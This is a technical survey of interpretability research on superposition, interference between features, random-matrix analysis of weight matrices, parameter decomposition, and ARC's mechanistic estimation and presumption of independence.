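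Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, whatever the network's design and even if it may make some errors. The number of features that n neurons can represent may be exponential in n. The limit on computation arises because, if a network can be set up to compute any chosen list of ANDs, different lists need different weights, so the weights must store enough bits to identify the list. A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so it takes 39 bits to identify one pair and 39 million to identify a list of a million pairs. To store that many bits at 8 bits per entry, a square weight matrix needs at least 2,200 rows, one for each neuron.

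Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches the limit, using about √m·log m neurons for m ANDs. It makes no errors on inputs with a bounded number of active features, so stacked layers of this kind don't accumulate noise. The layer that computes all pairwise ANDs uses even fewer neurons, but this does not contradict the limit, because that layer always computes the same function. Selecting particular ANDs for the next layer requires additional weights, which have to store which ones to select.

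### Features as codes over neurons

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit describe a feature by the set of neurons that compute it, which they call its code. To compute x₃ AND x₆, for example, a layer might connect both inputs to neurons 4 and 10 with weight 1 and subtract 1 at each neuron. Each neuron then outputs 1 if both inputs are active. Other ANDs use other sets of neurons, and two features interfere only if their codes share a neuron. A layer of 100 neurons has about 3.9 million four-neuron codes, and two random codes share only 0.16 neurons on average.

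Adler and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean formulas and looked at which weights were positive, negative or close to zero. These patterns acted as codes for the inputs, and inputs that belonged together in the formula had matching codes much more often than expected by chance. For some of the networks, the researchers could work out the whole computation from the weights alone, without the activations. As the formulas grew, the networks ran out of room for separate codes and their accuracy collapsed. Most of these networks had a single hidden layer, so the results are weak evidence about whether deep networks use such codes.

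The proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and researchers disagree about whether ordinary training finds them. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), much of the dispute concerns a network with 50 neurons that must apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that the usual version mostly exploits a term in the task that mixes the inputs. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) changed the loss from the square of the errors to their fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily. The resulting network coded each feature over a few neurons, much like the random codes of Hänni and colleagues, though the paper calls the match "suggestive rather than exact". Whether a network computes in superposition may therefore depend on the loss.

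### A test in language models

If language models compute in superposition, they should correct interference without erasing the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models. They pushed an early activation in a chosen direction and measured how large the push had to be before an activation near the end of the network changed substantially. A model that corrects interference should react to a push along one feature but resist a push of the same size spread over several, since the spread-out push looks more like noise.

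They fitted an exponent p to the results. With p = 2, a push halfway between two equally sensitive directions is as effective as a push along either. With a higher p, the halfway push must be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) to have the same effect. A response with p = 2 also can't single out more directions than there are dimensions, and superposition requires more.

For directions obtained by contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", p was about 2.3. It was also above 2 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, but about 2 for random directions and for principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. The effect is small, since with p = 2.3 a mixed push has to be only about 5 per cent larger than a push along one feature. But it appeared in all six models, and the controls suggest that it is not a general property of large perturbations.

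### Overlaps that training arranges

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the overlaps are far from random. Training often places features at the corners of regular shapes such as the pentagon, or in pairs that point in opposite directions. When one feature in an opposite pair is active, the readout for the other is −1, which a ReLU sets to 0. One dimension can therefore hold two features without error, as long as they are never active together.

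These models usually assume that features occur independently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used real text instead. They trained autoencoders to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. Words that often occurred together got overlapping directions, which helped the network reconstruct them. "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas", for example. In 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better than when it was the only word in the input. Related words could also contribute to the output for "Beatles" when it was absent, but the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed most of these false positives.

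Prieto and colleagues found this arrangement especially in networks with few dimensions or with weight decay. If 10,000 words each get their own direction of length 1, the squared weights add up to 10,000. If the words are instead projected onto the 800 main patterns of co-occurrence, the squared weights add up to only 800, so weight decay, which penalises squared weights, favours the projection. The two arrangements can coexist in one network. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words could be read adequately without a ReLU, while another 4,073 needed one.

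The √(k/d) formula doesn't hold for correlated features, because it assumes that the overlaps of the active features have independent signs. If 50 active features all overlap with an inactive one by +1/64, the interference is 50/64, or 0.78, instead of the predicted 0.11 or so. The inactive feature's reading then exceeds the threshold of 0.5 every time. In a network like those of Prieto and colleagues, this reading might be a reasonable guess from context.

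### What overlaps in language models look like

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured how much the output directions for different tokens overlap in four families of language models. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d as the width d increased, as it would for random directions. They connect this to scaling laws, the regular decline in loss as models grow. If a model's remaining errors come mainly from interference, and the loss is proportional to squared interference, the loss should also fall as 1/d. Across the four families, the part of the loss that depended on model size fell as 1/d^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent.

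The match does not establish that the overlaps are random. When there are many more unit vectors than dimensions, no arrangement can keep all the overlaps much below 1/√d. For 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, a perfectly even arrangement, if one exists, would make every overlap 0.0150 in size, while random directions have a typical overlap of 0.0156. The two arrangements differ much more in their largest overlap, which would be about 0.1 for random directions. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, training moved the directions of the most frequent features much closer to the even arrangement than they had been at random initialisation. Average squared overlaps are therefore a poor test of randomness, and so is the loss exponent, which depends on the same average.

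In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) searched sparse autoencoders for two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, for pairs of latents with unrelated descriptions but similar directions. Many pairs with overlaps above 0.4 appeared in both models. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, an overlap of 0.4 is about 11 standard deviations above the mean for random directions, so chance would almost never produce such a pair. The directions therefore can't be random and spread evenly over the whole space. Random directions confined to a much smaller subspace could overlap this much, but they would not explain why the same pairs appear in both models.

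Gong and colleagues then tested whether the shared pairs predict the behaviour of larger models. They began prompts with text that activated one latent of a pair and checked whether words related to the other latent entered the model's 30 most likely next tokens. The table gives success rates for two of the larger models.

| Target words and model | Strongly interfering text | Weakly interfering text | Random text |
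|---|---|---|---|
| Locations, Llama 3.1 70B | 28.2% | 23.1% | 24.5% |
| Locations, Gemma 2 9B | 12.7% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Numbers, Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Numbers, Gemma 2 9B | 29.9% | 30.6% | 27.2% |
| Science, Llama 3.1 70B | 48.2% | 43.6% | 42.2% |
| Science, Gemma 2 9B | 20.4% | 19.3% | 20.2% |

The advantage over random text was at most six percentage points here, and there was no clear transfer for several other kinds of words. Gong and colleagues nevertheless state on a slide for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 that superposition in large language models "is NOT random". The shared pairs are better evidence for this than the success rates.

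The shared pairs may also be more related than they seem. Language models asked to judge 459,229 of them found a plausible indirect association in 27.7 per cent. In a separate test, a model was given two pairs with equally dissimilar descriptions but different overlaps, and had to choose the more closely related pair. It chose the one with the larger overlap 64.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Gong and colleagues suggest that "Beethoven" and frustration, for example, may be linked through the composer's deafness. If so, some of the interference could be the helpful kind that Prieto and colleagues describe, and different models could learn it from similar text.

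### Noise that more data does not remove

Dmitry Vaintrob, who worked on the constructions with Hänni, argues that superposition makes some noise irreducible, even with unlimited data in which all features have the same statistics. In his experiments, a network received lists of 3,072 numbers and had to remove small random errors from them. Without the errors, two or three numbers in each list were 1 and the rest were 0. The network's hidden layer had only 1,024 neurons. In a comparison network with more neurons than inputs, the trained weights took five values, apart from tiny numerical deviations. In the network with superposition, the weights formed a few clusters and were scattered seemingly at random within each one.

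Vaintrob attributes the scatter to what physicists call frustration. Suppose three magnets sit at the corners of a triangle, and each pair has the lowest energy when its magnets point in opposite directions. At most two of the three pairs can do this at once. Similarly, the loss would be lowest if all 3,072 feature directions were perpendicular, which is impossible in 1,024 dimensions. Many compromises are about equally good, and training settles on one whose pattern of positive, negative and near-zero weights looks random. Some features then overlap more than others, and every weight shifts slightly in response.

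The pattern of signs determines the scatter, because there is usually only one best setting of the weights near a given pattern. The scatter is therefore at most pseudorandom relative to tests that do not use the whole pattern. Even this may overstate its randomness, because two of the clusters had further structure that Vaintrob's theory did not predict. The network also used an unusual nonlinearity, chosen to make the theory tractable.

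### Noise relative to a scale

Vaintrob sees such noise as partly good news for interpretability, because physicists can often describe the large-scale behaviour of a noisy system without tracking its details. They do this with renormalisation, which repeatedly averages over fine details and works out how the remaining large-scale quantities affect each other. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting the method to neural networks.

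Greenspan and colleagues propose defining noise relative to a researcher's chosen level of detail, quantity to predict and acceptable error. A component counts as noise if ignoring it keeps the prediction within that error. For example, a large sparse autoencoder may split a feature for scientists into separate features for Einstein and Turing. The difference between them may be irrelevant when predicting whether a text is about science but relevant when predicting which name comes next. A counting lemma is also specific to one quantity, although Greenspan and colleagues do not make that comparison.

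Whether interference disappears at a larger scale depends on how the errors are correlated. Averaging 100 readings with independent errors of 0.11 reduces the error to 0.011. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the error of the average is 0.036, and averaging more readings cannot reduce it below about 0.035. The correlated overlaps that Prieto and colleagues found could have this effect, so a researcher would have to measure the correlations before treating interference as a small-scale detail.

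Greenspan and colleagues want to prove that changing only the ignored components cannot alter the chosen quantity by more than a stated amount. They do not claim to have such a proof, and they expect the first ones to cover toy models under restricted conditions. It is also unclear what should play the role of scale in a network, since nothing there corresponds directly to distance or energy.

Random feature directions alone could not guarantee that interference stays small on every input. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 50 randomly chosen active features typically change the reading of an inactive feature by about 0.11. But the 50 features that overlap most with it would raise its reading to about 3.2, more than three times the reading of an active feature. A bound for every input would therefore also have to limit which features can be active together.

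## Separating learned weights from noise weights

Interference changes from one input to the next, but it arises from weights that stay fixed once training ends. These weights start as random numbers, so one way to find out what a network has learned is to look for properties of its weight matrices that a random matrix would almost never have.

### A null model for a weight matrix

Every matrix W has a singular value decomposition:

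W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along one direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value sᵢ, and outputs the result along another direction uᵢ. The vᵢ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the uᵢ.

The Marchenko–Pastur law, which dates from 1967, describes the singular values of a large random matrix. Suppose the matrix has n rows and m columns, with n at least as large as m, and its entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Almost all its singular values then lie between

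σ√n·(1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n·(1 + √(m/n)).

For n = 4,096, m = 1,024 and σ = 0.02, the range is 0.64 to 1.92. For a square matrix with the same n and σ, it is 0 to 2.56. Singular values inside the range form the bulk, and those outside it are outliers.

Martin and Mahoney's *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) was an early paper to apply the Marchenko–Pastur law to trained networks. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which treats the weight matrix W as a signal matrix plus a noise matrix. One fits the law's curve to the singular values of W, then attributes the bulk to noise and the outliers to signal. *SETOL* (2025) similarly associates large outliers with information that helps a network generalise.

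Removing the large outlier singular values from a weight matrix W splits it into a structured part and a pseudorandom remainder, as is done in combinatorics, though papers on weight spectra do not usually describe it this way. The basic pieces are the rank-one matrices uvᵀ, for unit vectors u and v. The correlation of W with such a piece is uᵀWv, which never exceeds W's largest singular value, so the remainder correlates only weakly with every rank-one piece. For a random matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the largest correlation is about 3 per cent of the matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The remainder is pseudorandom with respect to rank-one matrices, but other tests may detect structure in it.

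In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) tested the null model on image classifiers, including one with three hidden layers of 512 neurons that sorted small pictures into ten classes. After training, most singular values of that network's second hidden layer still followed a slightly modified Marchenko–Pastur curve. The gaps between neighbouring singular values and the entries of most singular vectors also passed tests for randomness. Only the vectors belonging to the largest singular values clearly failed, which suggests that they hold the learned information.

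Thamm and colleagues also explain how a matrix could pass all these tests and still contain learned information. Suppose a student network learns to copy a teacher network of the same design perfectly. If the teacher's weights are random, the student's weights will look random too, although they contain everything it has learned.

Thamm and colleagues also trained a classifier in such a way that its weights barely moved. The singular values of its second hidden layer stayed close to the Marchenko–Pastur curve. But when they restored that layer's initial weights, accuracy on new pictures fell from 50.4 to 42.3 per cent. The layer had learned something, but the changes were too small to show up against the random initial weights. They showed up only in the difference between the final and initial weights, which one can calculate only with a saved copy of the initial weights.

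It is also unclear how well the null model fits in general. Martin and Mahoney reported that the singular values of modern networks have a long tail that follows a power law, which would leave no sharp edge between signal and noise. Thamm and colleagues dispute the power law, which their tests ruled out in six of eight cases.

### Small singular values and the bulk

A singular value below the range is as unlikely in a random matrix as one above it. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) reports values both above and below the range in the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B. Values below the range can occur only in matrices that are not square, because the range for a square matrix starts at zero.

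Staats and colleagues checked whether the outliers reflect the data by comparing the singular vectors with the principal components of the matrix's input activations. In one BERT matrix, vectors at both ends of the spectrum overlapped by more than 0.5 with at least one principal component. The best match for a random direction in 768 dimensions would be about 0.12. Vectors in the bulk overlapped much less than those at the ends.

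They then sorted the singular values of each type of matrix in Pythia into ten equal groups by size, set one group at a time to zero throughout the network, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. But in the matrices that lead into and out of the neurons, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing intermediate ones. A small singular value can have a large effect if the input is large in its direction. For example, a singular value of 0.2 and an input of 30 give an output of 6, while a singular value of 1 and an input of 1 give an output of 1.

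The small singular values mattered more after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. When the team removed the smallest tenth from BERT and then fine-tuned the model to answer yes-or-no questions, its accuracy stayed within the error bars of ordinary runs. When they fine-tuned first and then removed the values, accuracy fell sharply. According to the later conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning relies on these values, and warn that pruning them could undo a model's alignment training. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because fine-tuning could have repaired the damage when the values were removed first. The experiment also didn't involve any alignment training.

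These results count against equating large singular values with signal, but they still support using the Marchenko–Pastur range to locate learned information. A study of larger models casts doubt on that use too. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) removed singular values from attention layers. In these layers, the query and key matrices determine which positions a head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. The table shows accuracy before and after the removal on three multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, and PIQA covers everyday physical tasks. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on HellaSwag and MMLU, and about 50 per cent on PIQA.

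| Model and values removed | Number removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, outliers in all four matrices | 112,458 | 81.4 → 25.6% | 62.7 → 26.9% | 82.3 → 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, random bulk values in all four | 186,273 | 76.0 → 71.0% | 45.8 → 32.9% | 79.0 → 75.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, random bulk values in output matrices | 47,676 | 82.1 → 78.9% | 66.0 → 60.6% | 81.2 → 79.7% |
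| Llama 3 8B, random bulk values in value matrices | 7,013 | 82.1 → 64.9% | 66.0 → 25.4% | 81.2 → 77.9% |

The first two rows are hard to interpret, although they seem to show that the outliers are the signal. The "outliers" in Mistral make up about a third of the singular values in these matrices. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise level by dividing the median squared singular value by one plus the ratio of the matrix's sides. If the upper edge follows from that estimate by the standard formula, even a purely random square matrix would have 31 per cent of its singular values above the edge, or about 1,290 out of 4,096. That is not far below the average of 1,392 that they count in the value matrices of Llama 2. The comparison also removes equal numbers of outliers and bulk values, but not equal amounts of energy. The bulk values removed from Llama 2 held about a tenth of the energy,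 while its outliers held around four fifths.

The result in the last row is harder to dismiss. Removing about a fifth of the singular values in Llama 3's value matrices, all of them supposedly noise, reduced MMLU accuracy to the level of guessing. Dewage and colleagues suggest that the learned structure in these matrices is spread over many singular values because several attention heads in this model share each set of keys and values.

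A network can depend on weights that have learned nothing. Staats and colleagues froze the first two layers of an image classifier at their random starting values and trained only the later layers. The network reached 46 per cent accuracy. They then set singular values in the first two layers to zero until they had removed 80 per cent of the total. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing, while a fully trained network still scored 50 per cent after the same treatment. The later layers of the frozen network had learned to depend on details of the random transformation, so the first two layers were not removable noise, even though training had never changed them.

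### Weights between features

Singular vectors are perpendicular, so they cannot match features in superposition one for one. A more direct approach is to calculate the virtual weight between two features by multiplying the matrices on the path from one to the other. Because thousands of features share a few hundred dimensions, nearly every pair has some virtual weight, even if the two are unrelated.

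Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the unwanted connections interference weights. Their informal note reuses the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses a list x of 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The virtual weights are the 10,000 entries of U = WᵀW. With enough dimensions, U could have a 1 for each feature's connection to itself and a 0 everywhere else. But U passes through only 20 dimensions, so its rank is at most 20. If all 100 diagonal entries are 1, the other 9,900 entries must have a typical size of at least 0.2.

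Olah and colleagues give two main definitions of interference weights:

- The interference in a weight is the difference between its observed value and its ideal value, the one it would have without compression.
- An interference weight is one whose removal lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

The first definition divides each weight into two parts, while the second classifies whole weights. For example, if a weight should be 1 but is 0.8, the difference of −0.2 is interference under the first definition. Under the second, the whole weight is real because the network does worse without it.

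One can see both kinds of weight by training the toy network twice with different random seeds and plotting the virtual weights of one run against those of the other. The real weights are clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights are independent between runs. With longer training, the real weights agree perfectly, and the interference weights become more regular but still do not agree. The comparison works because the features are the network's inputs, which are the same in both runs. In a language model, researchers would first have to match the features, which often change between runs of a sparse autoencoder.

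In this toy network the real weights are also larger than the interference weights, so a size threshold would separate them. Olah and colleagues then replaced the copying task with a more complicated one and compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions, to match more closely what they had seen in language models. In this version, the sizes of the real and interference weights overlapped.

Applying either definition to a large model would take a great deal of computation, since ten million features form 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues also consider whether researchers can ignore interference weights when they check a model's alignment. These weights do affect the computation, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter much less for alignment than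 real ones, but they are not fully convinced.

### Measuring interference in a small language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the second definition to a one-layer transformer trained on English text and computer code. The model has 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its neurons with the 4,096 features of a transcoder and multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and the scores of possible next tokens, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. With the transcoder's error added back, the expanded model computes exactly the same function as the original. Each path between these units runs through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so training could not set the virtual weights independently.

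Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the predictions change when one removes it, expressed as a KL divergence. For a weight w that leads directly to the score of one token, the formula is

effectiveness = ½·w²·E[s²·p(1 − p)],

where s is the strength of the source on a given input, p is the probability of the target token, and E is the average over the training text. A large weight can therefore have very little effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active. Suppose the source is a token that makes up one in 1,000 tokens of text. A weight of 2 towards a token with probability 0.000001 has an effectiveness of 2 × 10⁻⁹. A weight of 1 towards a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is 40,000 times as much.

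Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For the same kind of weight, it is

E[ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·t],

where t is 1 if the target token really comes next and 0 otherwise. If w is positive, the first term is negative, because the weight takes probability away from all the other tokens. Only the second term can make up for this, so a positive weight towards a token that never comes next is always harmful.

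The model contains weights of this kind. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. If training could have adjusted this virtual weight independently, nothing would have pushed it to become large. Other paths reliably outweigh it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second.

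Large weights are sometimes useful. The largest weights from one feature for Chinese text lead to the first bytes of Chinese characters, and they are very helpful. But the largest weights from a feature for the ends of French and other European words lead to Arabic tokens, and these are ineffective or harmful. Large weights can also cancel. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but its direct weight from the line-break token is small, and its largest positive direct inputs come from positions in the text. The attention layer supplies almost exactly the opposite input for each position, so the two add up to a nearly constant value.

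### A continuum instead of two groups

Turner and colleagues found no gap between learned weights and noise weights, so one cannot simply remove the noise and study the rest. The effectiveness of the weights from "IN" varies by ten orders of magnitude and follows a smooth bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Across the whole model, the least effective weights have almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle are a mixture of helpful and harmful, and only the most effective are consistently helpful. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training creates strong pressure to correct a harmful weight that changes many predictions, but little pressure to correct one that hardly changes any.

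Removing the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. The model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for assigning every token the same probability. Choosing which weights to remove by their size raised the loss much more. But removing 85 per cent still leaves about 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the original model has parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1 per cent, roughly the original number, the model performed much worse.

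A better measure than effectiveness would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 per cent had positive mean helpfulness. The benefits are very unequal. Keeping 2.43 per cent of all weights would preserve 90 per cent of the total benefit, while preserving 99 per cent would take 13.6 per cent of all weights, or about 45 million. These estimates come from removing one weight at a time, so they could miss interactions, such as those between the position weights that cancel each other. They are also averages over the training data, so a weight that matters only in very rare situations would look like noise.

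The harmful weights in the sample together did only about a thirteenth as much harm as the helpful ones did good. The main obstacle to a readable model is therefore the number of helpful weights. Turner and colleagues attribute this number to the basis, the set of tokens and features between which they calculated the weights. Suppose the model has learned that upper-case tokens tend to follow upper-case tokens. With 1,000 upper-case tokens, this rule takes a million weights between individual tokens but only one between two groups. In combinatorics, too, the number of pieces in the structured part depends on which basic pieces one allows. Turner and colleagues expect that in a better basis nearly all the weights would be ineffective or harmful, and the few helpful ones would describe the computation.

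### Splitting the parameters instead

Parameter decomposition looks for such a basis in the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. The pieces have rank one, as in the singular value decomposition, but they don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

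The method selects pieces by their effect on the output. For each piece and each position in a text, an additional network estimates a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by some number between g and 1 and checks whether the model's output stays the same. A piece with g = 1 must stay intact, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount, even to zero. The remainder Δ always has importance 0, so the method treats it as removable by definition. Training pushes the importances towards zero so that each position needs as few pieces as possible.

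Two pieces can cancel, like the position weights in the line-break feature, so that removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output. The method therefore requires the output to stay the same under every combination of permitted reductions, and it counts both pieces as important. Testing every combination is impossible, so Bushnaq and colleagues test some random ones and some that an optimiser has chosen to change the output as much as possible. Their method builds on two from 2025. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition used pieces that were each as large as the whole network, which took too much memory. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition introduced rank-one pieces but tested only random combinations.

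Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 were needed at each position. The original model had a loss of 2.71. Deleting only the remainder raised the loss to 2.72, and randomly reducing the unimportant pieces as well raised it to 2.84. Keeping only the pieces with non-zero importance gave a loss of 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The remainder therefore has almost no effect, but the supposedly unimportant pieces together still have a noticeable one.

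The result was much worse when an adversary chose the reductions to do the most damage. After 20 optimisation steps, the search found a combination that changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, far more than if the model had given all 50,277 tokens the same probability. The worst case is far from the typical one, as with the errors in compact proofs. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but without it the split supports claims only about typical reductions.

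The pieces appear to correspond to particular abilities. In *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a LessWrong forum post, an experimenter took a German-related piece of a model with 67 million parameters and trained only the number that multiplies it. This destroyed the model's ability to predict German text. With small amounts of German training data, it also preserved English better than a standard fine-tuning method that changes many more numbers, when the two were compared at the same loss of German ability.

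Parameter decomposition reproduced the original model better than transcoders did for a given number of active pieces when each method used its usual training objective. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the methods matching objectives, this general advantage disappeared, although parameter decomposition did better on tests that differed from its training. Turner and colleagues point out that one can also calculate virtual weights between parameter components, and that these will include similar noise from interference.

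Learned weights may also not add up at all. Olah and colleagues imagine two features that share one dimension, one positive and the other negative, and a network that must double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features. Adding a separate weight of 2 for each would give 4, so the shared weight behaves more like a maximum than a sum. The shared weight could be treated as a single component in this simple case, but they describe others in which features share their weights only partly.

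### Training with sparse weights

Another option is to prevent the clutter during training. Turner and colleagues describe work by Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero and then pruned them further to isolate the circuit for each task. Sparser weights made the circuits easier to interpret but the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off. A related method keeps the language model unchanged and trains a transcoder in which each feature can depend on only a few earlier ones.

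A sparse network is a new network, so its circuits do not explain how an existing model works. They may not even explain the sparse network. When Drori repeated the experiment, some of the circuits were small and interpretable but did not reflect the model's computation. The search rewards circuits that reach a low loss with few weights, and a pruned circuit can do this differently from the full network. Turner and colleagues avoid retraining, but their pruned model is not a working version of the original. Each virtual weight is a product of shared matrices, so no change to the 2.9 million original parameters would remove the connection from "IN" to "utions" without changing others.

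## Assuming independence unless structure is shown

Turner and colleagues found no gap between the learned weights of their small language model and its noise weights. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) first estimate a network's behaviour as if its weights were random, then count as structure whatever makes that estimate inaccurate, without trying to sort the weights into learned and noise.

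### The presumption of independence

The presumption of independence means treating quantities as independent until one knows a reason they are not. ARC uses twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, as an example. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln n of the whole numbers near n is prime. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln n)². Summing this over all n up to a million gives about 6,250 pairs, but there are actually 8,169.

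The prediction does not allow for every prime except 2 being odd. If n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, and allowing for this doubles the prediction to about 12,500. If n leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, n + 2 is a multiple of 3, and allowing for this multiplies the prediction by 3/4. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and every larger prime bring it to 8,248, within 1 per cent of the true number. Each correction replaces one assumption of independence with a known dependence and keeps the other assumptions.

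None of this proves anything about twin primes. In combinatorics, mathematicians have to prove that the remainder is pseudorandom before they can ignore it. The presumption of independence doesn't require such a proof, so it can be applied to objects too complicated for one, but the resulting estimate can be badly wrong without warning.

Another of ARC's examples is whether a number has an even or an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated ones. Among the first million whole numbers, 499,735 have an even number and 500,265 have an odd number. The difference of 530 is what one might expect from a million coin flips, which typically give a difference of about 1,000. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the difference for the first N numbers grows more slowly than N to any power above 1/2. Even that statement is weaker than saying that whether the count is even or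 odd is independent from one number to another.

The example also illustrates what ARC means by a mechanistic estimate. Suppose each number below 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and someone checks 100 of these numbers at random and finds 60 even and 40 odd. The sampling estimate of the average score is 0.2, on the assumption that the other numbers resemble those checked. For the mechanistic estimate, the scores are presumed to be independent and to average zero, so the checked numbers contribute their total of 20 and the rest are expected to contribute nothing. The estimate is therefore 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

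### Coincidences and reasons

Assuming independence is reasonable only if someone could point out why the assumption fails when it does. Timothy Gowers proposed a no-coincidence principle for mathematics, which holds that anything that looks like an outrageous coincidence happens for a reason. ARC adds that the reason should be fairly short.

In 2025 ARC turned this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which transform strings of bits so that every output comes from exactly one input. In a circuit on 30 bits, for example, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The probability that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit where none do needs an explanation.

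The conjecture states that some efficient algorithm can check such explanations. For every circuit without a match, the algorithm must accept when given some advice string whose length is at most polynomial in the circuit's size. For 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice string may make it accept. This requires less than a proof, because the algorithm may wrongly accept a few circuits that do have matches. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could decide exactly whether a circuit has a match, and the conjecture would be true. Disproving the conjecture would therefore prove that P ≠ NP.

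### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants estimates of this kind for events too rare to sample. Suppose an AI system fails disastrously only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with probability one in a million. The probability of failure is 10⁻¹⁸, so a test would need around 10¹⁸ random inputs to find one failure. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results.

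The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets a standard for such estimators. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate of its average output whose expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. According to the matching sampling principle, every network design has a mechanistic estimator that can do at least as well. For every setting of the weights there must be an explanation, not much longer than the weights themselves, that allows the estimator to

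- finish in the time of 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor,
- keep its squared error at or below ε² times the variance.

In this form, the explanation could contain the answer. So ARC requires one explanation to work for a family of questions about the network, and measures the average error over randomly chosen questions.

An example from ARC shows what an explanation should include and what it should leave out. A circuit takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. The default expectation is an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49, a difference that can be detected by sampling about 10,000 inputs. The cause may be that different parts of the circuit are correlated because they reuse the same bits. If so, the explanation should describe this reuse.

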